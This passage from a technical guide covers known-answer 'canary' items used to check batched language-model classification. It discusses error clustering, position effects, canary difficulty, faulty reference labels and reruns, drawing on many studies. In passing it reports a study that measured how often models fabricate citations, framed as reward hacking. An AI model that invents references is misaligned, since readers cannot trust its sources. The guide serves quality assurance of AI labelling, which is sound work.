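| GPT-5 mini, 400 | Sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 mini, 400 | Specificity | 0.92 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.01 |

With one abstract per prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about 14 relevant abstracts in every run. The number varied so little that it must have missed largely the same abstracts each time, which makes these item errors. GPT-5 mini showed no clustering at 100 abstracts per prompt, but at 200 and 400 its results varied two to three times as much as they would if errors were unrelated, and its specificity at 400 varied more than ten times as much. The published intervals are rounded and based on ten runs, so the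 smaller ratios, such as the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash at 100, may not be meaningful. The large ones suggest that errors cluster when a batch is too big for the model.

Chen and colleagues also found errors concentrated in a few replies. They used only items that a set of comparison models had labelled correctly when given them one at a time, then asked for a label on every item in prompts of 2 to 2,000 items. Only 22% of Grok 4 Fast's replies contained a wrong item label, but those replies averaged 117 wrong labels each. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 13% and 5.5. These averages combine all the batch sizes, and the largest prompts would produce the most errors per reply even if errors did not cluster at any given size.

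Another approach is to check whether labels change more often at the boundaries between batches, as they should if each batch has its own bias. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, had a language model label the turns of long conversations for three kinds of behaviour, 30 turns at a time. For two labels, changes were rarer at the recorded boundaries than elsewhere, and for the third they were slightly more common. The test is inconclusive because the recorded boundaries may not match the batches the model saw. It also counts label changes, which may be correct, rather than errors.

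The best evidence against clustering comes from Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*. They chose problems that a model had solved in all three separate attempts and put 3 to 20 of them in one prompt. With ten difficult science questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. But the losses tended to occur on the same problems regardless of which others were in the prompt. Individual problems' accuracy losses at different batch sizes had a correlation of 0.81 within a model, but only 0.24 between models.

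Li and colleagues attribute this to the models reasoning less about each problem. With *k* problems in a prompt, the reasoning on each one shrank to roughly *k*^−0.54 of its usual length (the median over models and datasets), or about a fifth at 20 problems. The models then fail problems that need long reasoning but still reason enough to solve those that need little. Accuracy did not fall on two sets of questions that need little reasoning, one of which had one-word factual answers.

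If classification works the same way, batching adds errors on borderline abstracts in every batch, but an easy canary still passes each time. The problems tested were mostly in mathematics and science, so the result may not fully carry over. The result and the spread between runs suggest that the premise behind canaries holds for models near their limit, and that most of the extra errors in moderate batches are errors on individual items. At a batch size of 20, canaries mainly guard against occasional faults, such as shifted or constant labels. Nobody seems to have measured how often these faults occur.

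### Position within the batch

A model can label the start of a batch well and the rest badly. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro score passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a query. They shuffled the passages 15 times to separate the effects of position and content. With 30 passages per prompt, the models told relevant from irrelevant passages about equally well at every position. With 90, the models could barely do so near the end, and GPT-4o also had trouble in the middle.

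Overall accuracy fell too. On a set of COVID-19 passages, Nova Pro's area under the precision-recall curve was 62% with one passage per prompt, 60% with 30 and 45% with 90. These models are now old, and newer ones may handle longer lists.

A more recent experiment suggests that the order of items still matters. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave 15 models a set of texts and asked which of two labels was more common. With 2,000 texts, changing only their order changed every model's accuracy by at least 40 percentage points. The models generally did best when the texts of the majority class came first, and order also had an effect with 100 texts. They read 222 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 72% of these, the model mostly mentioned consecutive texts from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. The task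 required only one answer for the whole set, so it was easy to skip texts. A classifier that has to return a label for each item may be less likely to skip any.

Weaker evidence comes from an exam for dental specialists. Dhaimade and Henderson (2026), in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, put all 331 questions in one prompt. GPT-5's odds of answering correctly fell by about 0.3% with each further question (p = 0.035), and the decline did not appear when they asked the questions one at a time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats.

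### Shifted labels

Position also matters when labels shift. In the worst case, the model adds an invented "no" at the start of its reply and leaves out the last label, so the first abstract gets the invented "no" and every other abstract gets the label meant for the one before it.

If the labels are otherwise correct, a positive canary in the example job reveals this shift about 96% of the time, and a negative canary about 4% of the time. Adding a positive canary to the same batch raises the negative canary's chance of revealing it to about 8%, because the positive canary sometimes comes just before the negative one.

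If a share *π* of the items is positive, a positive canary reveals a full shift with probability 1 − *π* and a negative canary with probability *π*. In a balanced task, each would catch about half of these shifts.

Shifts that start partway through the reply are harder to catch. If shifts are equally likely to start anywhere, one positive canary in a random position catches a little under half of them. It is more likely to catch shifts that start early, which displace more labels, so the shifts it catches account for nearly two-thirds of all displaced labels.

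### Where to place canaries

No experiment appears to have compared canary positions, so the advice on placement is inferred from tests of position effects and from the arithmetic of shifted labels.

The simplest rule is to give each canary a new random position in every batch. A canary in a fixed slot tests only one part of the reply. A canary in the first slot sits where models tend to do best, and it misses any shift that starts later. One in the last slot catches most shifts, but it passes if the model loses track in the middle and then recovers. Random positions also let the operator check the log to see whether canaries fail more often further down the batch. If they do, the operator should try smaller batches.

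Random placement is probably enough for a batch of 20, since the models in the experiment by Korikov and colleagues performed evenly across 30 passages. For a batch of 100, the operator can divide the prompt into thirds and put a positive canary at a random place in each. This always covers the start, middle and end, and it catches about 82% of shifts that can start anywhere, compared with 74% for three positive canaries placed entirely at random.

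The real items should be in random order too. Some direct evidence supports this. When the models scored each passage 15 times, the best relevance judgements always came from a method that shuffled the batches, though shuffling made no consistent difference to a single pass. Shuffling helps the canary check by spreading difficult abstracts over many batches, which makes it more likely that a cluster of errors was caused by the batch itself.

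### Whether canaries change the other labels

A canary is part of the prompt, so it may affect how the model labels the real items, for instance by changing the mix of classes. In the example job, adding one positive and one negative canary to each batch doubles the share of positives from 4.2% to 8.4%, and batches that had no positives now have one.

If a model tends to give a certain share of "yes" answers, a canary that adds a "yes" might make it stricter with borderline abstracts. Or the canary might make the model more lenient by making relevant abstracts seem more common. Hida and colleagues did not vary the mix of relevant and irrelevant abstracts within a review, so their results don't show which is more likely. Llama's labels did not change when the prompt stated the true share of relevant studies, but adding a relevant abstract could have more influence than stating the share.

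The model could also compare other abstracts with the canary, and a borderline abstract may look irrelevant next to one that is entirely about AI safety. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that uses such an effect by adding a scored example to the prompt to anchor the grading model's scale. The model doesn't see a canary's label, so a canary probably has a weaker effect.

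Other items in a batch can improve a model's accuracy as well as reduce it. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports higher accuracy when a model compares related questions in one prompt, but warns that poorly matched questions can make the answers worse. Pipal and colleagues found that several models assigned topics to tweets more accurately in larger batches, and suggest that seeing the other tweets helped the models tell the categories apart.

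*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested this kind of influence directly in 21 small models that return probabilities for fixed answers. The test keeps one question the same, changes the other questions in the request, and checks whether the probabilities move by more than 0.05. For 19 models, the answers didn't depend on the other questions, and the two exceptions came from how those models process a batch. All the questions in a request were about one shared text, so the test didn't cover separate abstracts. An LLM classifier reads all its items in one prompt, and an operator shouldn't assume it would pass.

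A similar test would settle the matter for a particular job. The operator takes, for example, 200 batches of 20 abstracts that people have already labelled, and sends each batch in four versions:

- without canaries;
- without canaries again, to see how many labels change anyway;
- with one positive and one negative canary;
- with two ordinary abstracts in place of the canaries, to separate their effect from that of a longer batch.

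The model, the prompt and the order of the real abstracts stay the same. If canaries have no effect, adding them should change no more labels than the plain repeat does. The operator should count changes from "yes" to "no" and from "no" to "yes" separately, since a shift in one direction matters more than a few random changes.

The 4,000 abstracts would include about 168 safety papers. If 5% of these changed label, the margin of error on the net change would be about 3 percentage points, so the test could miss a small effect. Correlation within batches would widen the margin, which the operator should account for by resampling whole batches. Whatever the result, any estimate of the classifier's accuracy should come from prompts that contain canaries, so that it includes their influence.

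The operator can use the same data to test whether errors cluster, by comparing the error rate on real abstracts in batches where a canary failed with the rate in batches where both passed. If the two rates are similar, the canary results don't help predict errors on the other items in their batch. With a 5% failure rate, 200 batches would contain only about ten failures, so a reliable comparison would need several thousand batches or a batch size large enough to reduce the model's accuracy.

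## Tests of models on easy and hard items: which canaries to choose

A canary should pass in nearly every good batch and fail in as many bad ones as possible. An easy canary rarely causes a false alarm, but the model may still label it correctly while mislabelling subtler items in the same batch. Harder canaries fail in more of the bad batches, but they also fail in some good ones, as other hard items do.

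In the two-state model, a harder canary fails more often in both good batches (at rate *a*) and bad ones (at rate *d*). The table applies three assumed pairs of *a* and *d* to the example job, with two canaries per batch and 5% of the 2,790 batches failing.

| Canaries | *a* | *d* | Failed batches caught | Good batches blocked | Alarms that are real | Chance of failure after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
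| Very easy | 0.1% | 30% | 71 | 5 | 93% | 2.5% |
| Clear | 1% | 60% | 117 | 53 | 69% | 0.9% |
| Hard | 15% | 70% | 127 | 736 | 15% | 0.7% |

The best canaries are the hardest texts that the model still labels correctly almost every time. Replacing very easy canaries with clear ones catches 46 more failed batches and adds 48 false alarms. Replacing clear ones with hard ones catches only ten more failed batches but adds nearly 700 false alarms, so the operator would have to rerun 31% of the job.

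No study appears to have measured *d* for canaries of different difficulty. Most of the evidence below comes from tests that gave the model one item per prompt. It helps show what a pass on an easy item means and which items fail for ordinary reasons, but it doesn't show how often batches fail.

### What a pass on an easy item shows

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) directly compared easy and realistic items in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They tested seven language models as judges (classifiers that label another model's output). Each judge received a question, a short reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer contained a false claim.

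The researchers first gave each judge six simple cases that covered the rule in the prompt. These included a correct answer, a correct answer with a true extra detail, a correct answer with a false detail, and a refusal to answer. All seven judges got all six right.

They then used the same prompt on 900 realistic answers that a person labelled. Agreement with that person, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.218 to 0.779, depending on the judge and on which model wrote the answers. Two people who independently labelled 300 of the answers reached 0.808.

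Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, had the weakest result. It disagreed with the person on 119 (40%) of the 300 answers written by Mistral-7B, and in 117 of those it had accepted an answer with a false claim. It missed 76% of the false answers in that set, although it had correctly labelled all six simple examples, which covered both classes. If it had also been wrong on 40% of simple examples, it would have labelled all six correctly only about 5% of the time, so the simple examples were easier.

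The researchers used the six cases only to confirm that each judge could apply the rule to a plain example. A must-pass canary is a similarly narrow check, repeated in every batch. A pass suggests only that the model was still reading the text and applying the rule at that point in its reply.

All seven judges also disagreed with the person more as answers got longer. The three that agreed best disagreed on 4 to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), but on 18 to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Longer answers contain more details to check, so the effect may be smaller for abstracts. But a two-sentence canary among 200-word abstracts is probably still easier than the items it is meant to represent.

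Simple cases can also expose a badly worded rule. An earlier version of the prompt told judges to count any claim that wasn't in the reference answer as a hallucination. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 sound answers by Mistral-7B, compared with 40 under the corrected rule. The two rules treat a correct answer with a true extra detail differently. An operator should run such a case before the job starts, since a wrong rule affects every batch and rerunning a few of them won't help.

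### Difficulty depends on the model

People can't easily judge how difficult an item will be for a model by reading it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built 2,092 pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted error. The error was an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, an exaggerated claim or a missing condition. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers and, in a separate call, rated each error's subtlety from 1 to 5. If the rating was below 4, GPT-4o tried again, up to three times. After these retries, 79.4% of the errors were rated 4 or higher.

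Seven judges then chose the better answer in each pair. On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most kinds of error. The subtlety rating predicted the judges' mistakes only weakly, with a rank correlation of −0.115. An operator should therefore choose canaries by measured pass rates rather than by ratings of how easy they look.

The judges' accuracy differed far more on the 245 pairs that at least one of them had got wrong. On invented facts, it ranged from 12.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 92.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a spread of 79.9 percentage points, compared with only 14.1 points on missing conditions. Choosing pairs by the judges' own mistakes exaggerates such differences, so the researchers also built 139 hard pairs without using the judges' results. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall (76.3%) but got only 36.7% on missing conditions, while GPT-4o-mini scored lowest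 overall (51.1%) but second-highest on missing conditions (51.7%). The ranking on missing conditions is uncertain, because only 30 pairs tested them and guessing would give 50%.

A canary that suits one model may be too hard or too easy for another. An operator who reruns blocked batches with a different model needs to test the canaries separately on that model.

The difficulty of an artificial canary also depends on which model wrote it. Judges scored up to 40 points lower on flawed answers written by Claude than on those written by GPT-4o, even when the errors had the same subtlety rating. Real abstracts avoid this problem and are more likely to match the style of the other items.

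### Pass marks set in advance

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), an evaluation of a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, uses a rule much like the must-pass rule. Ren used language models to grade the assistant's answers and tested the graders first. One grading task was to decide whether an answer met criteria written by physicians. For this task, Ren compared five graders with physicians' labels on 6,853 examples. The table shows three of them and a trivial grader that always answers "met".

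| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement when physicians said "met" | Agreement when physicians said "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| gpt-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

Llama-4 Maverick had the best overall agreement but correctly marked fewer than half of the unmet criteria as unmet. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because the share of criteria it marked as met was closest to the physicians'. An operator testing canaries should likewise look at the pass rate for each class separately.

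A second task was to find claims that the assistant's sources did not support. Ren set validation gates for this task in advance, and gpt-oss-120b failed them because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Ren replaced it with two other models used in sequence, the first to flag suspect answers and the second to sort the flags by cause.

These gates tested whether a model could do a task at all, while operators use canaries to decide whether to accept a single batch. But the result shows that a model that does well on one labelling question can fail a related one, so an operator who changes the question needs new canaries. Setting the pass mark beforehand also matters, because it is easy to excuse a failed canary after seeing the result.

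The failure also suggests using negative canaries that resemble the target class but clearly fall outside it, as refusals do when the target class is hallucinations. In the example job, one could be an abstract about using cameras to spot missing hard hats on building sites, which involves AI and safety but isn't about AI safety. A model that only matched keywords would probably misclassify it, but would pass a canary about matrix multiplication.

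A gate covers only the items that go through it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) measured how often language models invent references. A program looked up each citation in databases, and a judge model examined only those the program had not confirmed as real. Accepting the program's "real" verdicts without review had worked on earlier data, but it failed on the new citations. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of answers with fabricated citations from 57% to 74% among instruction-trained models asked for citations.

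Canaries should go through every step that real items do, including any filter that runs before the classifier. They should also cover the main kinds of real item. If every positive canary is about deception, the check may not reveal that the classifier has stopped recognising papers on interpreting models' internal workings.

### When the reference label is wrong

A failed canary is evidence about the batch only if the canary's label is right. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited cases from six physics benchmarks where leading models had been marked wrong, and found that 63% of these cases were due to mistakes in the benchmarks. Physics problems are much harder to write than yes-or-no canaries, so this figure can't be used as an estimate for canaries. Still, when a strong model repeatedly fails a known-answer item, the operator should recheck the answer.

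A wrong reference label can reverse the check. Suppose the operator lists an abstract as a negative canary, but it is about AI safety. A working model answers "yes", so the program blocks the batch, while a model that answers "no" to everything passes this canary. If the abstract is one of 20 negative canaries used in rotation, it will appear in about 140 batches and block nearly all the good ones. These false alarms would be more than twice the 53 expected from the whole job with clear canaries.

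In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed Label-in-a-Haystack, a method that can help find doubtful labels. The researchers give the model a prompt with a set of labelled examples, including the text in question with its current label. They then ask the model to classify that same text, without telling it to copy the label. The model usually repeats a plausible label. If it gives a different one, the researchers treat the current label as suspect.

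The tests mainly covered emotions and moral values, where more than one label can be reasonable. On a set of tweets labelled with emotions, the more capable models reproduced the dataset's labels much more often than random labels. When the prompt contained a random label, their answers were closer to the dataset's label, even though the prompt did not include it. Smaller models copied both the dataset's labels and random ones more readily. The method also worked on a question-sorting task with objective answers.

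People then judged whether a sample of the tweet labels were reasonable.

| Model | Labels it reproduced: judged reasonable | Labels it did not reproduce: judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42 of 60 | 12 of 39 |
| Llama-3 70B | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

When GPT-4 failed to reproduce a label that was in its prompt, this was strong evidence against the label. People preferred GPT-4's answer to the dataset's 41 times out of 56. But when GPT-4 classified tweets in the ordinary way, without the label in the prompt, people preferred its answer only 28 times out of 60. So an ordinary disagreement between a model and a reference label is weak evidence about which is wrong. The samples were small, the raters were six colleagues of the researchers, and the models are now old.

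An operator can run candidate canaries through the same test before the job. If the model doesn't reproduce a label that is in its prompt, the label may be wrong, the text may be ambiguous, or the model may consistently misread the text. A person should recheck the label, but in all three cases the text is a poor must-pass canary because it would keep blocking good batches. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since some models also copy random labels.

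The models also rejected labels that combined several annotators' answers more often than labels from individual annotators. This is a reason not to settle a disputed canary by majority vote.

### A selection procedure

The operator starts with real texts of the same kind as the items in the job. At least three people label each text separately, using the written definitions that will go into the prompt, and the operator keeps only the texts on which they all agree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide evidence for this rule in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They repeated 14 text-classification tasks from political science with 13 models and three human coders. The models disagreed more with people and with one another on texts that divided the human coders. Clarifying a vague definition improved agreement among both people and models, so a split vote may also be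 a reason to revise the prompt.

Models can fail even items that people agree on, so the operator has to measure how often the model passes each canary. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models did better on features that people agreed on more, with a correlation of 0.61. But on synchronous singing, where people agreed almost perfectly, the best model's F1 score was only 0.75. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) removed label errors and ambiguous questions from parts of 15 benchmarks and found that leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems.

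These trial runs should use ordinary batches, with the candidate in a different position and among different items each time, because batching can change a model's labels. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had a model label each text five times and kept labels that appeared in at least four runs. Requiring only four correct labels in five runs would be too lenient for a canary. A text that the model gets right 80% of the time would pass that test 74% of the time, and would then block one good batch in five.

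The same text would pass a stricter test, 20 correct labels in 20 runs, only about 1% of the time. A canary with a 5% failure rate would still pass 36% of the time, but its failures will show up later in the job's log. With 20 canaries of each class in rotation, each appears in about 140 batches, so a 5% failure rate would produce about seven failures. Testing 40 candidates 20 times each, two per batch, takes 400 batches, or about 14% of the example job. The operator can run these tests in real batches and keep the labels from each batch in which both candidates were labeled correctly and later joined the pool.

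The pool needs canaries for every class that matters, and they should be similar to the real items in length and style. Rotating them limits the damage from any one bad canary and makes it harder for a model to recognise a repeated test item.

No canary should appear among the worked examples in the prompt. In the Label-in-a-Haystack tests, models readily reproduced a label that was already there, and moving the labelled text among 15 examples made little difference. A canary included in the examples could therefore pass even if the model had stopped applying the rule. If the canaries come from the papers being classified, the operator should also remove them from the real items, so that the same abstract doesn't appear twice in a batch.

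Before the job starts, the operator can test the whole check on deliberately wrong batches. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a similar trial of software tests. The researchers wrote 16 broken programs, and the tests caught 15. They missed a program that sorted a list it should have left alone, because the only relevant test used a list that was already sorted. For canaries, the operator can take stored replies, change every label to "no" or move all the labels down by one, and count how often the check blocks the altered replies. This requires no new calls to the model.

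Because edited replies can't show whether a canary is too easy, the operator can test it in batches large enough to make the model miss many real positives that people have already labelled. A positive canary that keeps passing in those batches is too easy to reveal that kind of failure.

### Three candidates in the example job

An operator might consider three abstracts as positive canaries. The first describes a method for training language models to report when they haven't completed a task, and never uses the phrase "AI safety". The second introduces a survey called "AI Safety: An Overview" and repeats the phrase in every sentence. The third presents a way to guarantee that small changes to an image won't make a classifier mislabel it. Some people count this as AI safety, and others consider it ordinary reliability work.

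The invented results below come from 20 normal batches and 20 batches so large that the model misses half of the real safety papers.

| Abstract | Readers who answer "yes" | Correct in normal batches | Correct in oversized batches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting unfinished tasks | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | Must-pass canary |
| AI safety survey | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Too easy |
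| Guarantees for image classifiers | 2 of 3 | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Too ambiguous |

The first abstract is a good canary because the model always gets it right in normal batches but, when the batch is too large, misses it about as often as it misses the real safety papers. The survey would still catch a model that answers "no" to everything, and it would reveal shifted labels as well as the first abstract would. But it would fail to detect nearly all the batches in which the model recognises obvious safety papers and overlooks the rest.

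The third abstract fails in 35% of normal batches. In a pool of 20 positive canaries, it would block about 46 good batches on its own, nearly doubling the number of false alarms. It fails most often in the oversized batches, but one failure is weak evidence that a particular batch is bad.

### Hard items as scored gold items

The image-classifier abstract can still be useful as a scored gold item, which doesn't block a batch if the model gets it wrong. Before adding it, the operator decides whether the definition of AI safety includes this kind of work, writes the decision into the prompt, and labels the abstract to match.

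*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used known-answer items to test its labelling process. The researchers had a language model insert subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates and numbers, into accurate text. They then ran the altered text through their usual labelling process to measure how many of the inserted mistakes it found and how many of the mistakes it flagged were real.

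If the classifier in the example job gets 70 of 100 hard abstracts right, its accuracy on such abstracts is about 70%, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The operator can use this score to compare prompts or models, but it will understate accuracy on the whole job if the set has a larger share of borderline papers than the real data. A person should also review the reference label whenever a strong model gets one of these items wrong, as the physics audit suggests, because hard items are the most likely to have doubtful labels.

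## Repeat-run studies: what re-evaluating a failed batch achieves

When a canary blocks a batch, the operator still needs labels for the 20 abstracts in it. Rerunning the batch helps only if the cause of the failure goes away, and a pass on the second run doesn't prove that it has. How often a blocked batch fails again is unknown. Repeat-run studies mostly compare labels on single items, so they show how often item errors recur but give only indirect evidence about batch failures.

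### When a second run repairs a batch

The result of a rerun depends on what went wrong. The table gives the likely effects, inferred from how each fault arises.

| Cause of the failed canary | Same request again | Change most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| A random slip, such as a skipped abstract | Usually repairs the batch | None |
| A canary that the model sometimes misreads | May fail again | Fresh canaries |
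| An unlucky order of abstracts | Probably fails again | New order |
| One text that disrupts the whole reply | Probably fails again | Splitting the batch |
| Too many items for the model | Often fails again | Smaller batches |
| Label words or instructions that favour one answer | Fails again | New prompt |
| A model that can't do the task | Fails again | Another model, or a person |

A rerun can also replace good labels with bad ones. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, worked out when a retry is worth making. The repair rate is the share of wrong results that a retry fixes, and the damage rate is the share of right results that it spoils. If the retry always replaces the first result, it pays only when the share of alarms that are real is above this value:

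```
break-even share = damage rate / (repair rate + damage rate)
```

Hegde tested retries with Llama-2-7B, a weak and now old model, on 1,319 school maths problems. A detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retries corrected 58 of the wrong answers but made 50 of the 67 right ones wrong, a net gain of only eight. Of the flagged answers, 87.6% were wrong, barely above the 85.9% needed for retries to break even.

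Batches should have a much lower break-even share, because rerunning a good batch rarely produces a bad one. If rerunning turns 5% of good batches bad and repairs half of the failed ones, the break-even share is about 9%. In the worked example with two clear canaries, 69% of alarms are real, so rerunning is worthwhile. But if rerunning repairs only 1% of failed batches, the break-even share rises to 83%, and the operator should change something before trying again.

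### Why an identical request can return the same fault

Some programs store each reply and return the stored copy when the same request arrives again. A rerun through such a program returns the old labels, including the faulty ones, without calling the model, so the operator should turn this storage off for reruns. A provider's prefix cache, by contrast, saves the calculations for the opening part of a prompt, and the model still generates a new reply. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines cases in which reusing a prefix changes the answer.

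Even a genuine second run starts from the same texts in the same order. Many operators also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero, so the model favours its most probable answer each time. Small differences can remain. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this is because a server processes requests in groups, and the make-up of the group can affect the arithmetic. Some serving software has an optional mode that removes this variation, so repeating a request exactly should reproduce the fault.

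Raising the temperature isn't always possible. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface rejects temperature settings for its reasoning models, and DeepSeek's documentation says the setting has no effect on DeepSeek's reasoning models. Changing the canaries and the order of the abstracts works with any model because it changes the input.

### Repeated judgments compared with independent votes

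If errors were random, the operator could run each batch several times and take the majority label for each abstract. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested whether repeated judgments behave like independent votes. Seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. The test used 250 items with human labels and three versions of the prompt, one of which left out the reference answer. Each model rated every item ten times with each prompt, for a total of 52,500 judgments. The temperature was 0.7, so a model could rate the same item differently each time.

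The standard way to analyse such ratings is a latent class model, which treats each item's true label as hidden. It assumes that items with the same true label have the same error rate and that each rating is an independent draw. Zhang and Martinez instead used a beta-binomial latent class model, which gives each item its own probability of a "yes". That probability is drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values from 0 to 1) whose average depends on the true label. An item rated wrongly once is then more likely to be rated wrongly again.

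The new model needs one extra number, *ρ*, the correlation between two ratings of the same item. The number of independent ratings that *N* repeated ratings are worth is:

```
effective ratings = N / (1 + (N - 1) x rho)
```

Ten ratings count as ten independent ratings when *ρ* = 0 and as only one when *ρ* = 1. On the 150 items that were evenly split between right and wrong answers, *ρ* ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repeats would add little, because the equivalent number of independent ratings cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. For Qwen3-32B, ten ratings counted as 1.34, and twenty would count as an estimated 1.37.

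The standard model ignores this correlation, which makes a classifier look much better than it is. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and item set, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the true value every time. The beta-binomial intervals contained the true value in 90% of cases on the evenly split items but in only 57% on a harder set.

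In the researchers' simulations, a majority vote of ten ratings raised accuracy from 86% to nearly 100% when the ratings were independent, but made no difference when they were highly correlated (*ρ* = 0.9). These values may not apply to large commercial models, and each prompt held only one item. The results suggest that a rerun can remove a shifted list or a constant label but won't fix most errors on borderline abstracts.

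Larger models repeat their mistakes too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several variants, such as a paraphrase or a new order of answer options. About 60% of the wrong answers came with high agreement across the variants. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. When only the order of the options changed, the figure was 100%. Reordering the abstracts in a batch is a different change, but it probably won't correct the model's answer on an abstract it misunderstands.

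Models also repeat their mistakes on a task where a match by chance is unlikely. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models traced a path through an image and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on an image, the wrong sequences matched 42 to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

### Run-to-run consistency in screening studies

The repeat-run study closest to the example job comes from a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had GPT-5.4 screen the titles and abstracts of 1,131 records twice, a week or less apart. Both runs used the same prompt and the same 12 files, 11 with 100 records and one with 31, with a separate conversation for each file.

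The two runs agreed on 91.7% of records and disagreed on the other 94. Of the 316 papers that a reviewer later confirmed as eligible, the first run kept 261 and the second kept 262, but the two sets were not identical.

| Eligible papers | Second run kept | Second run missed |
|---|---|---|
| First run kept | 247 | 14 |
| First run missed | 15 | 40 |

The second run recovered 15 (27%) of the 55 papers that the first had missed and lost 14 (5%) of the 261 that the first had kept. The two runs had 40 missed papers in common, but would have shared only about nine if their misses were unrelated. The correlation between their misses is 0.68, within the range that Zhang and Martinez found on their evenly split items. The true recovery rate may be slightly higher, because the reviewer did not check the eligibility of papers that only the second run had kept.

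These are mostly item errors in a task where relevance is often debatable. For canaries, it matters whether the 94 disagreements were spread evenly over the 12 files or concentrated in a few, but the total doesn't show which.

Consistency varies widely between models, even at temperature zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) ran 12 models five times on 518 papers from two reviews, with one paper per prompt. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 (perfect agreement) for Llama-3.3-70B. All 12 models are now old.

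Llama was perfectly consistent, but on the larger review it was right about 66.8% of papers in every run, while a rule that excluded every paper would have scored 67.6%. *When Stability Fails* (2026) similarly reports that models in a gene-selection task gave nearly the same output each time but sometimes had no genes in common with the reference list. Two matching runs are therefore weak evidence that a batch is sound.

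Some label changes are normal in a rerun. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a model that classified 200 items a second time gave the same final label for 81.5% of them. The subject labels in Microsoft's Bing Chat project changed at a similar rate. An operator can't conclude from a few changed labels that the first run failed.

The *Beyond Accuracy* study recommends accepting a label automatically only when all runs agree, sending disagreements to people, and checking a sample of the unanimous labels. Repeat runs catch errors on individual items whose labels change between runs, which canaries miss, but five runs cost five times as much as one. Canaries let the operator save most repeat runs for batches that show a specific sign of trouble.

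### Repeated checking with regeneration

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, August 2026) proposes a stricter kind of retry, which it calls repeated checking with regeneration. One language model generates an answer, and *n* checkers, each a separate run of a language model, approve or reject it. If at least *k* of them approve, where *k* is the approval threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, the first model generates a new answer and the checkers vote again.

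The first test used a maths problem in which the user insists on a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials. A single checker approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. When the system required four approvals out of six, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In a second task, a customer-service model had to keep information confidential, and the failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%.

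Watts and Sokol proved that, if the answer with the highest approval rate is safe, well-chosen values of *n* and *k* make the failure rate fall exponentially as computation increases. The improvement comes from holding a larger vote on each answer, whereas generating more answers under the same vote only makes it more likely that one of them is approved.

Canary re-evaluation does not meet this condition. The output is the full set of labels for a batch, and the program approves it if every canary is labeled correctly. An output with no errors always passes, but so does one that labels every canary correctly and mislabels real items. The two tie for the highest approval rate, and checking the same output again can't separate them because its canary labels stay the same.

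Adding canaries to each run can have a similar effect to adding checkers, but only for faults that affect both canaries and real items. Adding more easy canaries won't help detect a fault that doesn't affect them.

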